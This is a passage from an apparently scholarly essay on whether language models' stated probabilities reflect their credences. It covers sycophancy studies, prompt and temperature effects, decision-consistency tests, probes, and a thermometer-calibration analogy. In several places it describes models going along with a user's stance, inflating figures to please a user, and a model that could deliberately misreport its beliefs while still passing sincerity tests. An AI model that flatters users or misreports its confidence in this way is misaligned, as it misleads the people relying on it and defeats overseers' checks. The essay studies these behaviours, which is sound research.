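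Botas and colleagues tried to keep evidence out of the prompts. They chose claims on which users were unlikely to know anything the model didn't, told the prompt writers not to introduce evidence, and dropped any prompt in which either of two judges found some. The judges flagged only 0.6% and 1.5% of prompts, which suggests the instructions worked. However, they agreed only modestly on which prompts to flag (a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

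The screen removes arguments and facts, but it can't remove the user's opinion, since that is what the experiment varies. An opinion can be evidence even when the user gives no reasons for it. Suppose that users who lean at 0.2 or 0.8 are right 55% of the time. A Bayesian who treated their opinions as independent evidence would score about 14, the same as Grok 4.6 in conversation. Assuming independence is generous to the model, because it has probably already read the arguments behind most people's views about social media or nutrition, so one more person's agreement should add almost nothing. A score near zero is a reasonable target for such claims, but not for claims about the user's own job or symptoms. Botas and colleagues also note that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could score well.

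The rise under instruction is harder to explain as updating. The screen for evidence is the same, yet all 18 models tested went along with the user's stance more when they had a task to complete. The researchers kept only prompts where an accurate view of the claim clearly mattered, as when a doctor who has misread a patient's symptoms asks for a report supporting discharge. A request for a report is no better evidence for the claim than a question, so a warranted update can't explain much of the difference. Most likely, models write what the task calls for and leave out their doubts. That would be distortion, but confirming it would require knowing the models' credences as they wrote.

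### Do Bayesian norms apply to language models?

Calling an update unwarranted assumes that the model should have updated differently. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask in *Are Language Models Rational?* whether any such norm applies to language models. A toaster with inconsistent settings isn't irrational, because norms of rationality don't apply to toasters.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a language model ought to be coherent depends on its training. A belief is defective if it is false, but the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective only if they predict badly. Since that text contradicts itself, a good predictor may have to contradict itself too. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for those states, and they can then count as beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model ought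 to be coherent, which for credences means obeying the rules of probability.

They support this with a theorem that James Joyce proved in 1998. If a set of credences breaks the rules of probability, some set that obeys them is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. For example, a model with a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation has a total squared error of 0.34 if the claim is true and 0.74 if it is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 give errors of 0.32 and 0.72, which are lower in both cases. Accuracy is therefore a reason for a model's credences to obey the rules of probability, even when nobody knows the right answer.

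However, coherence concerns credences held at one time. Bayesian updating is a norm for changing them over time in response to evidence, and Hofweber and colleagues argue that it doesn't yet apply to language models because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. People get evidence by perceiving the world and learning from others in conversation. A language model has no perception as such, and when a developer edits its weights or trains it further, its beliefs change, but not in response to reasons.

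That argument seems stronger for training than for prompts. A user's message could count as learning from others in conversation, and the models that followed professors more than strangers treated it much like testimony. *BASIL* also needs the norm of updating for only two of its three conditions, those in which somebody asserts something and we need a view about how far a model should move when it hears a new opinion. The no-opinion condition asks the model to suppose that the evidence holds, then checks the answer against other probabilities from the same model with the same weights. This tests coherence at one time, for which the norm that Hofweber and colleagues accept is enough.

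Either way, the test applies to the figures that a model states, which makes it a third standard besides correctness and credence. A model could state a prior of 0.60 for the Cannes prize, give the guide's reliability as 80% and state 0.857 after hearing from it. Those figures are coherent, and they would still be coherent if the film had won nothing, or if the model's credence had been 0.30 all along and it had inflated the prior to please the user. A model with incoherent credences would fail the test if it reported them honestly. Training that rewards coherent figures, as *BASIL* proposes, could therefore make a model's answers more coherent without making any of them a better report of its credence.

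## Why does calling a shift a distortion presuppose the credence?

Suppose two researchers ask the same model how confident it is that the little-known film won a prize at Cannes. One begins the prompt with "You are a film archivist" and gets 0.60. The other begins with "You are a film critic" and gets 0.80. Neither opening is evidence about the prize, so each researcher suspects that the other's prompt has distorted the figure.

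Who is right depends on the model's credence, and the two figures fit many possibilities. Here are four:

| Credence, archivist prompt | Credence, critic prompt | Error in the 0.60 | Error in the 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | +0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

If the model's credence is 0.60 under both prompts, the critic prompt inflates the reported figure. If it is 0.80 under both, the archivist prompt deflates the figure. If it is 0.70 under both, the two prompts distort the figure by equal amounts in opposite directions. In the bottom row, the word "critic" has changed the credence itself for no good reason, and both figures report the credence exactly.

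Each report $m$ is the credence $c$ plus an error $e$, so $m_A = c_A + e_A$ for the archivist prompt and $m_B = c_B + e_B$ for the critic prompt. The researchers know only $m_A$ and $m_B$, which leaves four unknowns in two equations. Assuming that the credence stayed the same still leaves three. Adding another prompt doesn't help, because it adds one equation and one unknown error. Running each prompt a thousand times would average out sampling noise but leave the same equations.

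To call the shift a distortion, the researchers need to know that the credence didn't change. To say which prompt distorted the figure, they also need to know roughly what the credence was, which is what they were trying to find out.

The model's credence could have changed even though the prompts contain no evidence. A rational model would not update on them, but an easily swayed model might when it reads the word "critic".

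### What follows without knowing the credence

If the credence did stay fixed, at least one of the two figures is off by 0.10 or more. No number is closer than 0.10 to both 0.60 and 0.80. More generally,

$$\max(|e_A|, |e_B|) \ \ge\ \frac{|m_A - m_B| - |c_A - c_B|}{2}$$

If the credence moved by 0.05, one of the figures must be off by at least 0.075. If it moved by 0.20, both could be exactly right.

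The same bound holds for averages over many claims. Kim and Kang's two prompts, for example, produced average probabilities of 0.149 and 0.732 for the same answers. If the models' average credence in those answers was the same both times, at least one of the two averages was off by 0.29 or more, though the bound doesn't show which.

A small shift doesn't show that the distortion is small, because the shift sets no upper limit on it. If both prompts had given 0.90, the lower bound would be zero, but the credence could still be 0.60. A figure that hardly moves, like the 90 or more that Ghosh and colleagues' small models nearly always stated, will look stable whatever the credence is.

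### The neutral prompt

The most common way to choose between the figures is to ask the question without assigning a role. Suppose the model then states 0.66. If the prompt without a role is the reference, the archivist prompt's figure is 0.06 too low and the critic prompt's is 0.14 too high.

MASK takes beliefs from a neutral prompt because pressure gives a speaker a reason to misreport, and removing it reasonably removes one source of error. We trust what someone tells a friend in private over what they say under threat, but we have a lot of independent evidence about how threats affect people's statements. For a language model, the claim that pressure makes statements less reliable is a hypothesis.

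A plain prompt also can't remove errors that training introduced into the model's stated confidence. If training rewarded hedging, the model might have a credence of 0.80 but state 0.66 under a plain prompt. The critic prompt would then have removed a distortion.

It is also unclear which plain prompt to use. Keeling and Street point out that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different probabilities, and that any rule linking credence to one of them favours that wording arbitrarily. The three formats that Ghosh and colleagues compared were all free of flattery, opinions and roles. They had decided in advance that a stable property should give rank correlations of at least 0.60 between formats, but none reached 0.30. Even the bare question was given to the chat models inside their developer's standard chat template, while the base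 model, which hadn't had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, got the raw text.

The plain prompt is a sensible reference for measuring how a role changes the figures that ordinary users see, because it only has to be typical for that purpose. It can serve as a reference for credence only if the figures it produces accurately reflect the model's credence.

### The average over prompts

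If no wording should count more than the others, perhaps we should average over many. The average for the archivist and critic prompts is 0.70, and each is off by 0.10.

Averaging across prompts works if the errors are as likely to be too high as too low, so that they cancel. They won't cancel if they have a common cause. A model that learned to sound sure of itself might overstate its credence by 0.10 under every prompt, and then the average would also be 0.10 too high. The average also depends on which prompts are included. If the researchers add three more roles that each yield 0.80, the average rises from 0.70 to 0.76, even though they have learned nothing new about the film and perhaps nothing new about the model.

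Zhang and colleagues' ratings show how much the choice of standard matters. The mean was 8.43 with no remark and 8.81 after praise, and the average over all four of their conditions is 8.625:

| Standard | Error with no remark | Error after praise |
|---|---|---|
| The plain prompt | 0 | +0.38 |
| The average of the four | −0.195 | +0.185 |

By the second standard, asking plainly distorts the rating slightly more than praise does.

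Keeling and Street consider pooling a model's answers over rewordings of the same question. They think pooling might deal with the arbitrary choice of wording, but would need its own theoretical argument for why the pooled answers should reveal the model's credence.

### The training settings

Keeling and Street discuss another option, which is to look for privileged settings of the program that runs the model. They think it plausible that models have credences but doubt that the usual methods track them. They also argue that scientists who attribute confidence to a model generally mean it literally, as a description of its credences.

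The choice of reference matters because if "the model is 80% confident" meant only "this prompt produced the figure 80%", then 0.60 and 0.80 would both be correct, each for its own prompt. Keeling and Street reject that reading partly because many of the scientists want models to report their own confidence honestly, not just to imitate a well-calibrated person.

The most obvious setting that could distort the figures is temperature. The network gives each token a score, called a logit, and its final step turns the logits into probabilities. For a token with logit $x_k$ and a temperature $T$, the probability is

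$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Suppose the prompt is "The film won a prize at Cannes. True or False?" and only those two tokens have any real chance. If the logit for "True" is higher by 0.405, the odds at a temperature of 1 are $e^{0.405} = 1.5$, which is a probability of 0.60. Any other temperature raises those odds to the power $1/T$:

| Temperature | Odds on "True" | Probability of "True" |
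|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 4.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.55 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.29 thus moves the figure from 0.60 to 0.80, even though the prompt stays the same. Keeling and Street argue that a model's credences, if it has any, are presumably encoded in its weights. Changing the temperature doesn't change the weights, so the share of sampled answers can't be a reliable sign of credence at every temperature.

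The sampling method can also distort the share. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold $p$. With $p = 0.5$, "True" exceeds the threshold alone because its probability is 0.60, so the model answers "True" every time and looks completely certain.

Keeling and Street propose using a temperature of 1, which is typically the value in training, and top-p sampling with $p = 1$, which excludes no tokens. Over many runs, the model in the example would then answer "True" 60% of the time, in line with the probabilities it learned.

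They think this deals with the distortion from the settings but leaves the link to credence unexplained. It shows that sampled answers reflect the network's own token probabilities, but we still need a reason to think those probabilities reflect its credences. A model trained only to predict text could represent a famous quotation as misattributed and still give the wrong author a probability of 0.60, because most writers repeat the mistake. The settings also give no reason to prefer one prompt over another. The archivist and critic prompts could yield 0.60 and 0.80 even if both were run at a temperature of 1 with full sampling.

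Even a single prompt at these settings can give both figures, depending on which tokens we count. Suppose the question is "Did the film win a prize at Cannes?" and the network gives these probabilities:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| "Sure", "absolutely" and other ways to say yes | 0.10 |
| "No" and its equivalents | 0.15 |
| "Probably", "perhaps", "unsure" and similar | 0.20 |
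| Irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle" | 0.05 |

Keeling and Street examine three rules, or "bridge principles", for deriving a credence from such a list. Counting only "Yes" gives 0.50, but leaves out the other ways to agree. Adding those gives 0.60, but the totals for yes and no then sum to only 0.75. Dividing by that sum gives $0.60/0.75 = 0.80$, but this leaves out "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. A better rule would have to combine the probability of saying "probably" with the degree of confidence that "probably" expresses, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to do that.

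### Ramsey's bet

A behaviourist would probably ask the model to bet instead of asking it for a number. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the philosopher Frank Ramsey called this way of measuring belief fundamentally sound but inexact, partly because some people enjoy betting and others dislike it. He also said that proposing a bet may change the person's opinion, just as a charge introduced to measure an electric field can rearrange the field.

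Suppose the model has a credence of 0.60 that the film won the Cannes prize, and a researcher offers to sell it a ticket that pays $1 if the film won. The model treats the offer as a hint that the researcher knows better, so its credence falls to 0.50 and it pays at most 50 cents. The bet correctly measures the model's credence at that moment, but the offer has already changed the credence that the researcher wanted to measure.

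Ramsey's problem is worse for language models than for people, because a model produces no output without some input, and the request for a figure or a bet is part of the input from which it computes its answer. A physicist measuring an electric field can use smaller and smaller test charges and see where the readings settle. Prompts have no obvious equivalent of a smaller charge, since cutting two words from a request might change the answer more than adding a page of irrelevant text.

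### How physicists came to trust thermometers

Physicists once had the same kind of problem with temperature. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls it the problem of nomic measurement in a 2004 book, which NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture slides quote. We can't observe temperature directly as a number, so we infer it from something we can observe, such as the volume of mercury in a tube. The inference needs a rule that connects the two, but we can't test the rule without already knowing the temperature.

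The choice of liquid made a large difference. People marked each thermometer 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, so the thermometers all agreed at those points. But when a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26. Similarly, two prompts might agree on everything the model is certain about and still give 0.60 and 0.80 for the Cannes prize.

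In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which thermometer liquid was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature of the mixture. Where the calculation gave 40, on a scale with boiling water at 80, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so mercury seemed by far the most accurate. However, De Luc had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. John Dalton disputed this, and neither man could check it without a thermometer he already trusted. Choosing the better-calibrated prompt has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the model's credences are calibrated.

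In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found a test that assumed much less. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, a property he called comparability. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that this showed air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, but didn't prove them correct. The test assumed only what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real property has no more than one definite value in a given situation.

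### Is the circle vicious?

If we need the credence to choose a reference prompt, and a reference prompt to find the credence, the reasoning is circular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Chang and Bas van Fraassen reply that a circle like this is vicious only if we insist on a starting point that presupposes nothing. For example, people began with a rough sense of hot and cold, used it to build crude instruments, and then used the instruments to correct that sense. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. He compares it to looking through his scratched glasses and seeing the scratches on them, a comparison the NYU slides repeat.

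One of Chang's examples shows how an experimenter can use a flawed measurement's own results to improve it. The experimenter wants to measure the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the vessel's own temperature affects the result. They guess a starting temperature for the vessel, measure the mixture, warm or cool the vessel to that reading, and repeat. Suppose the mixture alone would settle at 40°C, and the vessel stores a tenth as much heat per degree as the liquids do. If the vessel starts at 50°C, successive readings are about 40.9, 40.08 and 40.01, so the experimenter gets close to 40 without knowing the answer beforehand.

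A researcher could treat a reference prompt in the same provisional way. Suppose she starts with the archivist prompt because it sounds more neutral, then tries five rewordings of each prompt. The archivist versions give figures from 0.45 to 0.75, while the critic versions all give between 0.79 and 0.81. By Regnault's test, the critic prompt is the better instrument, so she switches. She then tries it on the toss of a fair coin and gets 0.80 again. The critic prompt was consistent only because it gives about 0.80 whatever the question, so she must revise her standard again. She has rejected two candidates without first knowing the credence in the Cannes prize.

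This is a good reply to the claim that the credence is unknowable in principle, but it doesn't show that the method will succeed for language models. Regnault could put two thermometers in the same bath and assume that they measured the same temperature. Two prompts might not measure the same credence, because each may change it. The principle of single value allows a credence of 0.60 in one situation and 0.80 in another, so a disagreement between prompts doesn't have to mean that either is inaccurate. The remedy for the vessel worked because the experimenter knew that the vessel pulled every reading towards its own temperature. We don't yet know in which direction a word like "critic" shifts the reported credence, or whether it shifts the credence itself.

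*Sensory Measurements* (Chang and Barwich, 2015) argues that tests of people's sense of smell face the same problem as measurements in physics, and that researchers also handle it by iteration. These tests are a closer comparison because they also depend on how a subject responds.

Agreement between different methods would help, but how much depends on why they agree. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured furnace heat by the shrinkage of clay pieces, while his critics preferred other methods. Chang, as quoted in the NYU slides, concludes that each of the critics' standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. That agreement was worth something because the methods relied on different physical processes, such as the expansion of air and the time a hot object takes to cool. Ten rewordings of one request to the same model are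 much less independent. If the model learned in training to state 0.80 whenever it is unsure, all ten would produce 0.80, so a stronger check would have to come from a different kind of evidence, such as the model's choices or its internal activity.

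## What evidence could fix a model's credence without using the right answers?

A model's choices can reveal differences that its stated probabilities don't show. If a model states 0.80 for every film but accepts bets on some and declines bets on others, it treats the films differently. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models to see whether one hidden number per case could account for both the probabilities a model states and the decisions it makes.

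### One number behind sixteen answers

Each model judged 500 cases in each of three domains. The medical cases were patient profiles from a US health survey, and the model judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The social cases were transcripts of Werewolf, a game with hidden roles, and the model judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. The scientific cases described social science experiments, and the model predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

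The researchers made 16 separate requests about every case. One asked for a probability as a number, and two asked for a rough probability, either as a label from "very unlikely" to "very likely" or as a range. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One decision was open-ended, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 came in groups of three that should get the same answer, for example:

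- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs four times as much as a false alarm.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

To get the best expected result, someone should say yes to all three if their credence is above 20% and no to all three if it is below. The same rule applied to the other groups, with thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

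For each case, Smolin and Wilder's statistical model has one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the language model's degree of belief. The chance of a yes to decision $j$ is

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is how readily the language model says yes to that request, and $\beta_j$ is how sharply its answer depends on $z$. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a higher $z$ makes a yes more likely. The decision threshold is the value of $z$ at which yes and no are equally likely, which occurs when $\text{logit}(z) = -\alpha_j/\beta_j$. With $\beta_j = 3$ and $\alpha_j = 4.16$, for example, the threshold is 0.20. The language model would screen a patient with $z = 0.30$ about 83% of the time and one with $z = 0.10$ about 8% of the time.

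The stated probability $m$ varies around $z$:

$$m \mid z \sim \text{Beta}\big(\phi z,\ \phi(1-z)\big)$$

This distribution has mean $z$, and a larger $\phi$ means less scatter. The labels and ranges follow a rule like the one for decisions, but with several cut-offs. Given $z$, the 16 answers are independent, so everything they have in common must come from $z$. These restrictions matter because a single number could encode any pattern of answers if the rules for decoding it were flexible enough.

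Smolin and Wilder estimated the rules on some cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they inferred $z$ from the probability judgements and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. Neither the fit nor the predictions use the right answers.

They scored the predictions by concordance, which is the share of pairs that the predictions put in the right order, counting only pairs of patients who got different answers to the same request. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95. Giving each case two hidden numbers, or allowing more flexible rules, didn't detectably improve the predictions. For the most capable models, the predictions also stayed accurate when the rules came from other domains and other ways of framing the decision.

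One stated probability was nearly as informative as all the other answers together. For the best models, it alone achieved over 90% of the full set's concordance above chance, which is 0.5. If the full set of answers gave a concordance of 0.90, for instance, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.86.

Weaker models were less predictable, and their answers depended on how the researchers framed the decision. They often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another form, though risk aversion could explain this. In the strongest models, these effects were mostly absent, and the estimated thresholds were close to the ones the researchers had instructed the models to use.

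This is good evidence that a capable model's answers about a case are consistent with each other, but weaker evidence for an internal state. Some of the agreement may come from the patient profiles, since two doctors who read the same profiles would also rank the patients similarly without sharing a credence. The method also assumes one $z$ for all 16 requests about a case, although Smolin and Wilder found in another experiment that a model's figure depends partly on the reasoning it happens to write first.

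### The stated probability sets the scale

The rule for the stated probability has no term like $\alpha_j$ that could make it too high or too low, so its average equals $z$ by assumption. If we read $z$ as the credence, the stated probabilities have no overall bias relative to credence before anyone collects any data. Smolin and Wilder say that they chose this rule to put $z$ on the scale of a probability, which suits their question of whether one number predicts behaviour. But when they call stated probabilities high-quality measurements of belief, they mean that the figures carry most of the information in $z$. Figures can do that and still be biased, just as a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high carries all the information about the temperature.

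The decision thresholds can reveal some errors of scale. Suppose a model quadruples the odds whenever it states a probability, so that it states 0.50 when its credence is 0.20, but bases its decisions on the credence itself. If it were told to screen patients at 20%, it would start screening when its stated probability reached 0.50, so its estimated threshold would be 0.50 instead of 0.20. The strongest models' thresholds were close to the instructed ones, which is evidence against an error that affects only their stated figures.

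But an error that affects every answer equally would not show up. Suppose that all 16 prompts quadruple the odds, which adds $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ to the log-odds:

| Credence | Stated probability | Screens at instructed thresholds of | Credence would justify screening at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.14 | 5%, 10% | None |
| 0.08 | 0.26 | 5%, 10%, 20% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 5%, 10%, 20%, 33.3% | 5%, 10%, 20% |

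This model's decisions about which bets to accept and how to weigh errors would match its stated probabilities perfectly, so all of its thresholds would be exactly where the instructions put them. Yet every probability it states is well above its credence.

More data from the same 16 prompts wouldn't help. If every prompt adds $\delta$ to the log-odds of the credence $c$, then $\text{logit}(z) = \text{logit}(c) + \delta$, and

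$$\alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z) = (\alpha_j + \beta_j\delta) + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(c)$$

A credence of $c$ with the larger constant therefore predicts the same decisions as a credence of $z$ with the original one. The stated probability averages $z$ in both cases. We have no reason to set $\delta$ to zero unless we assume that the stated probability has no bias.

A behaviourist would reject this description of the case. If a model states 0.57, bets as if the probability were 0.57 and screens patients accordingly, then 0.57 is its credence, and the 0.25 in the table refers to nothing. On this view the assumption is harmless as long as the model's decisions agree with its stated figures. A mentalist could accept that the model's credence is 0.25, but would need evidence from inside the network to show it.

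The method seems more promising for studying a change of prompt. A researcher could estimate the rules with plain prompts, keep them fixed and add a compliment to all 16 requests. If the stated probabilities rose but the decisions stayed the same, the compliment probably changed the report and not the credence. If the decisions moved by as much as the new probabilities imply, the credence probably changed too, unless the compliment inflated every answer equally.

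### Do stated beliefs explain decisions?

Smolin and Wilder tell the model what to aim for. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed tests that don't assume anything about the model's preferences. They asked the model for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They applied two tests to the results.

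The sufficiency test checks whether a model's stated probability includes all the information about the patient that its decisions reveal. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.30 that each of 100 patients is ill, and 30 of them are. It diagnoses the illness in 40 patients, of whom 20 are ill, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 10 are ill. The stated probability is perfectly calibrated, but the rate of illness is 50% in the first group and 17% in the second. The model must have had information that it left out of the stated probability.

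This test uses the right answers, but for a different purpose from calibration. It uses the diagnoses to check whether a decision contains information that the stated figure lacks. The result doesn't depend on whether the figure is too high or too low.

The monotonicity test checks whether the model moves towards the actions that suit an ill patient as its stated probability rises.

Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, in four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, but often by a small margin. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others, and two of those smaller averages could be zero. Random noise in the stated probabilities would also make a model fail this test, because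 a decision from a separate conversation would then add information. Nine combinations clearly passed the monotonicity test and one clearly failed.

Neither test can detect a model that inflates its reports. If we raise every stated probability but keep their order, patients who shared a figure still share one, and the decisions still move in the same direction. A model that believes 0.25, states 0.57 and acts on 0.25 looks the same as one that believes 0.57 but needs more certainty before it makes a diagnosis.

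A better test wouldn't solve this without further assumptions. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when its decisions match those of some nearly rational agent who believes the stated probabilities. They accept that passing is closer to a failure to refute the reports than to proof of their sincerity, and that a sophisticated model could deliberately misreport and still pass. Smolin and Wilder's method can detect an error confined to the stated probabilities because it assumes the model follows its instructions about costs and thresholds.

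Recalibration doesn't help a model pass the sufficiency test either. Yamin and colleagues adjusted the stated figures to fit the actual diagnoses without changing their order, and every combination still failed. This makes sense because if a model states 0.30 for two patients it regards differently, changing both figures to 0.35 can't recover the difference.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, measures what it calls "belief distortion". The researchers first asked six small models for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out. They then gave the models the same evidence with a decision to make and its payoffs. When the models answered without written reasoning, their stated probabilities moved by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond what sampling noise would explain.

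The payoffs of a decision aren't evidence of whether the student will drop out, so the shift can't be a warranted update. The models' reports may have distorted their credence, or their credence may have changed without warrant. Their decisions might have shown which of these happened, but between a quarter and a half of the decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same response. The study uses the payoff-free prompt as a reference and describes its measure as one of stability, not calibration.

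Fine-tuning reduced the excess shift to between 0.02 and 0.12. The training examples treated each model's own payoff-free probability as the right report, and the action that suits that probability as the right decision. If that probability was already inflated, the training would teach the model to act on it too. This could produce the shared error in the table above, although the training might also change the credence to match. A model's coherence is therefore weaker evidence about its credence after it has been trained to be coherent.

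### Do the probabilities fit together?

Researchers can also check a model's probabilities against one another, which doesn't require the right answers. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) examines inconsistencies among models' probabilistic beliefs. Smolin and Wilder cite it as evidence that models' stated beliefs break the rules of probability.

The failures depend on the model and the setting. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that beliefs elicited in separate conversations often violate basic requirements, such as that the probabilities of all the alternatives add up to 1. Stronger models are mostly coherent within one conversation, but there a model can adjust its later figures to fit its earlier ones. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* tests models from five families, all trained only to predict text, and finds that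 the larger and more capable ones follow Bayes' theorem more closely.

A model that honestly reported incoherent credences would fail these checks, as it would fail *BASIL*'s test. Yamin and colleagues found that models that did well on their decision tests didn't necessarily give coherent probabilities.

Consistency checks can detect some versions of the shared error. Suppose the model quadruples the odds of whatever claim it is asked about. If its credence that a patient is ill is 0.20, it states 0.50 for "ill" and 0.94 for "not ill", which add up to 1.44 instead of 1. If it instead quadruples the odds of illness whichever claim it is asked about, it states 0.50 for both, and it passes the check because these add up to 1.

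Checking whether a model's stated probabilities follow Bayes' theorem also fails to detect a lean towards illness. Suppose the model's credence that a patient is ill is 0.20, but it states 0.50. A medical test then gives a result that is four times as likely if the patient is ill. The credence should rise to 0.50, so the stated probability rises to 0.80. That is the correct update from 0.50, because the lean multiplies the odds by four both before and after the result.

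A check that averages over possibilities is harder to pass. Suppose the model thinks a patient is equally likely to smoke or not, and its credence that the patient is ill is 0.50 for a smoker and 0.10 for a non-smoker. If it doesn't know whether the patient smokes, its credence should be 0.30. If a distortion quadruples the odds in each case, the model states 0.80 for a smoker, 0.31 for a non-smoker and 0.63 when it doesn't know. But the average of 0.80 and 0.31 is 0.55, not 0.63. The figures would fit only if the model also stated a 66% chance that the patient smokes. A distortion can pass every such check only if a coherent reasoner could hold all the stated credences together.

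Comparing a claim with a lottery could sometimes remove the shared error. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe how to find out which of two claims a person thinks more likely by offering a choice between a dollar if one is true and a dollar if the other is. One of the claims could be that a ticket wins a lottery with a known number of winning tickets. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.25 in illness but quadruples the odds and states 0.57. If it also quadruples the odds of winning, the errors cancel, and it would be indifferent when 25 of 100 tickets win. If it inflates only the odds of illness, it would be indifferent when 57 tickets win, and the error would remain.

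Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that bets can reveal a language model's credence, because the model can't receive the money and might not want it. They therefore suggest looking for beliefs inside the network. Their objection to bets was strong in 2024, but it is weaker now that Smolin and Wilder have found that the best models treat hypothetical bets much like equivalent instructions. That result may show only that the models can calculate what a bettor should do.

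### A probe that learns from the answer key

The usual tool for looking inside a model is a probe. Researchers have to train it to detect the relevant patterns in the network's activity, often using claims that people have labelled true or false.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used such a probe to test whether models know more than they express. They asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and had another language model mark each one right or wrong. They then paired every right answer with every wrong one and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a given method ranks the right answer higher. With two right answers and five wrong ones, there are ten pairs, and a method that orders eight correctly scores 0.8.

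The probe learned, on a separate set of about 2,000 questions, to predict from the network's activity whether an answer was right. Measured by its scores, the models had on average 40% more knowledge than when measured by the best method based on token probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

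This is good evidence that the networks contain information they don't express. The probe is linear, so it can do little more than combine information already in the activity, and it was tested on questions it wasn't trained on. But the method relies on correctness twice, in the labels that train the probe and in the definition of knowledge. That is appropriate for measuring knowledge, but it becomes a problem if someone reads the probe's output as the model's credence.

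The earlier model has a credence of 0.9 in each of 100 claims, 70 of which are true. If its internal activity doesn't distinguish the true claims from the false ones, a probe trained on the right answers would learn to output 0.7 for each claim. If we took 0.7 as the model's internal confidence, a stated confidence of 0.9 would look 0.2 too high, even though it matches the model's credence. We would be mistaking bias relative to the right answers for bias relative to the model's credence. Yamin and colleagues similarly say that supervised labels add outside information and make it harder to interpret a probe's output as the model's belief.

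### Four criteria for a belief inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether something inside the network works like a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it obeys logic and the rules of probability, works for combinations of claims, and doesn't change when the same claim is reworded.
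- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding it works across subjects, from geography to arithmetic.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to determine its output.

No criterion is enough by itself. One early probe, trained only for accuracy, got over 80% of common facts right, but its accuracy fell to 40–60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added claims containing "not". A probe trained mainly for coherence also proved fragile. They suspect this is because too many properties of a claim are coherent, including whether most Westerners believe it.

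Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing that representation and watching the output. If they edit the network's activity so that it marks "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, a model that relied on that mark should stop recommending an umbrella. This test doesn't require the representation to be correct. Nobody has a comprehensive test yet, because the same belief can lead to different outputs depending on what the model is trying to do.

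The accuracy criterion seems at first to remove the distinction between credence and correctness. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence. They chose accuracy instead because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after training on much of the internet, and because true beliefs explain a model's success better than reasonable ones do. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where we have to start by assuming the speaker is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining.

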